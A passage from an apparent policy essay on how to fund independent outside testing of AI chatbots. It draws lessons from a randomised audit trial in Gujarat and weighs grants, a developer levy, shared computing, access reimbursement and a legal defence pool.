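Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they could not measure the effect of the common pool by itself. Raji and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the result in citing the trial as evidence that audits are more accurate when the money comes from a common pool. Duflo and colleagues expected each change to depend on the others. For example, a plant could still have bribed a well-paid auditor if there were no repeat visits, and an honest auditor could not have afforded the measurements without an adequate fee.

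Other research supports the same conclusion, but less firmly, because nobody assigned the inspectors at random. Raji and colleagues cite studies in which car owners chose garages that were lenient in emissions tests, and an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits in which inspectors were more lenient with places they had inspected before. But a financial interest does not always distort a report. One study of expert reports for takeover targets found no loss of quality when the experts had a chance to sell the client other services.

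### What carries over to AI

The auditors in Gujarat had a conflict of interest because they needed to please the plants. Outside evaluators of AI don't have that conflict, because the developer doesn't hire them. The trial is a stronger argument for reforming the audits that companies commission, such as HireVue's, than for funding campaign groups.

Some outside evaluators have the opposite incentive, since a group that raises money by warning about chatbots may benefit from alarming results. Duflo and colleagues did not study auditors who wanted to find violations, so we can't tell from their trial how large this bias is. But two parts of their system would help limit it. A funder could randomly choose which products a group tests, so the group couldn't target only companies it dislikes. The funder could also pay a second team to repeat a fifth of the tests without telling the first team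 which ones.

Repeat tests are harder to interpret for AI than for pollution. Engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar readings if conditions have not changed much, but two teams that test the same chatbot may disagree because the company updated it, its answers vary by chance or the teams define harm differently. The teams would need to agree on grading rules beforehand and run the tests within a few days of each other. A bonus for accuracy would make sense only for questions with clear answers.

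The reduction in pollution is even less likely to carry over. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, and Duflo and colleagues believe plants cleaned up because the regulator would now receive reliable reports. An accurate report on a chatbot may not reach anyone with comparable power.

### Ways to pay for it

Published test results are what economists call a public good. Any number of parents can use the same report on a chatbot, and a group that wants to warn the public can't charge everyone who benefits. Private firms can sell comparisons to businesses that buy AI, but those businesses mostly care about ability, speed and price. The market will therefore tend to supply too little evidence about harm to people other than the buyers.

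In the illustrative budget, each of the ten products accounts for $108,000 a year, or only about one cent per user if it has ten million users. That low cost doesn't make every test worthwhile, since a report has little value if it tells people what they already know or if nobody can use it. But one useful warning could justify the cost of many tests that find nothing.

Public grants are the simplest way to pay for this work, and can cover the salaries that make up most of the cost of testing chatbots. They should run for several years, so that groups can repeat their tests, and include money that a group can spend within days when a new problem appears, because a normal competition for research grants takes far too long. But a government could cut off a group whose findings it dislikes, or avoid funding tests of its own systems.

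**A levy on developers** would make the companies pay without letting them choose the evaluators. Raji and colleagues favour a central fund of this general kind for audits, and suggest an oversight board modelled on the one that a 2002 US law created for accountants. If ten large developers each paid $1 million, the levy would fund about nine programmes like the one in the budget. By comparison, Raji and colleagues cite a finding that listed companies spend an average of $2.2 million to comply with the 2002 law's financial reporting rules. Small developers could be exempt. The companies would lobby over who runs the fund, so a formula fixed in law would be safer than a contribution they could renegotiate after a bad report.

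Shared computing helps with models whose weights are public and with tests that need powerful processors. In MLE-Bench, a test in which agents enter 75 machine-learning competitions, one round takes 1,800 hours on a graphics processor. Hugging Face prices this at $2,700, about half the round's total cost. But outsiders can't use shared computing to run ChatGPT or Claude, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the weights.

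Free access to those models would fill that gap, but the developer could withdraw it after an unwelcome result and would know which accounts belonged to testers. A fund could avoid both problems by reimbursing evaluators who buy access as ordinary customers. Developers could pay into the fund without learning who had claimed the money.

A pooled legal defence fund would replace a small risk of a ruinous bill with a predictable expense. Suppose 50 groups each face a 1% chance per year of a lawsuit that costs $1 million to defend, which most of them could not survive alone. The chance that at least one is sued in a given year is about 40%. The pool would pay an average of $500,000 a year, or $10,000 per group. The real probabilities are unknown, and groups that expect to be sued would be the most eager to join. The pool could limit that problem by reviewing members' methods before publication,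 but the review must not be used to soften their conclusions.

Evaluators could also save money by sharing their full results. A Hugging Face article describes how a developer, a university, an auditor and a journalist can each pay for much the same test because earlier testers published only a final score. It recommends that testers publish every output in a common format. The article promotes a format its writers use, but the argument holds for any format. Kapoor and colleagues have released the full logs of their runs, so other researchers can look for new problems without paying to repeat them.

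### Objections to funding outsiders

More money could produce more bad studies. CCDH's test of violent prompts included no comparison with a search engine, and a larger grant would not have added one if nobody had thought of it. Funders can reduce the risk by requiring a written test plan, a comparison and publication of the outputs. Training also helps. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time on how to apply the health code, and a randomised trial in which training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent. Partisan groups that meet the funder's requirements can still do useful work because readers can check their evidence, and a funder that excluded them all would lose many of the people who first notice a harm.

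Several groups may also spend money on the same question. This is wasteful if they run identical prompts on the same version of a model and nobody has disputed the first result, but worth paying for if they use different methods. For example, CCDH and the New York Times reached very different totals for Grok's sexualised images, which showed how much the count depended on the definition. In Gujarat, the repeat visits deliberately duplicated earlier work and were probably part of the reason the auditors became more honest.

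Funders' priorities affect which risks get tested. A foundation that worries mainly about AI-designed weapons may not fund tests for discrimination in hiring, even if it never interferes with a result. This influence is subtler than a company's veto over a report, and publishing the methods won't reveal it, because they describe only the studies that were done. The best protection is to have several funders with different interests. Evaluators should also publish how much each funder gives, which would be more informative than a list of names.

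The most serious objection is that the same money might achieve more in a government institute or a cooperative evaluation. At the salary in the illustrative budget, the work for METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic would have cost only about $80,000. When inside access is available, paying for it is clearly the better use of money for dangers that arise before a model's release.

However, more money doesn't buy more of that access, because the developer decides how much to give, as Anthropic did with METR. A government institute with legal powers would be better placed, but Raji and colleagues judge that agencies have far less capacity than the task requires. For this reason, a 2022 US bill proposed 75 new posts at the Federal Trade Commission. But if a product is already on sale, an outsider can run another 3,000 trials for a further $9,000 without asking the developer.
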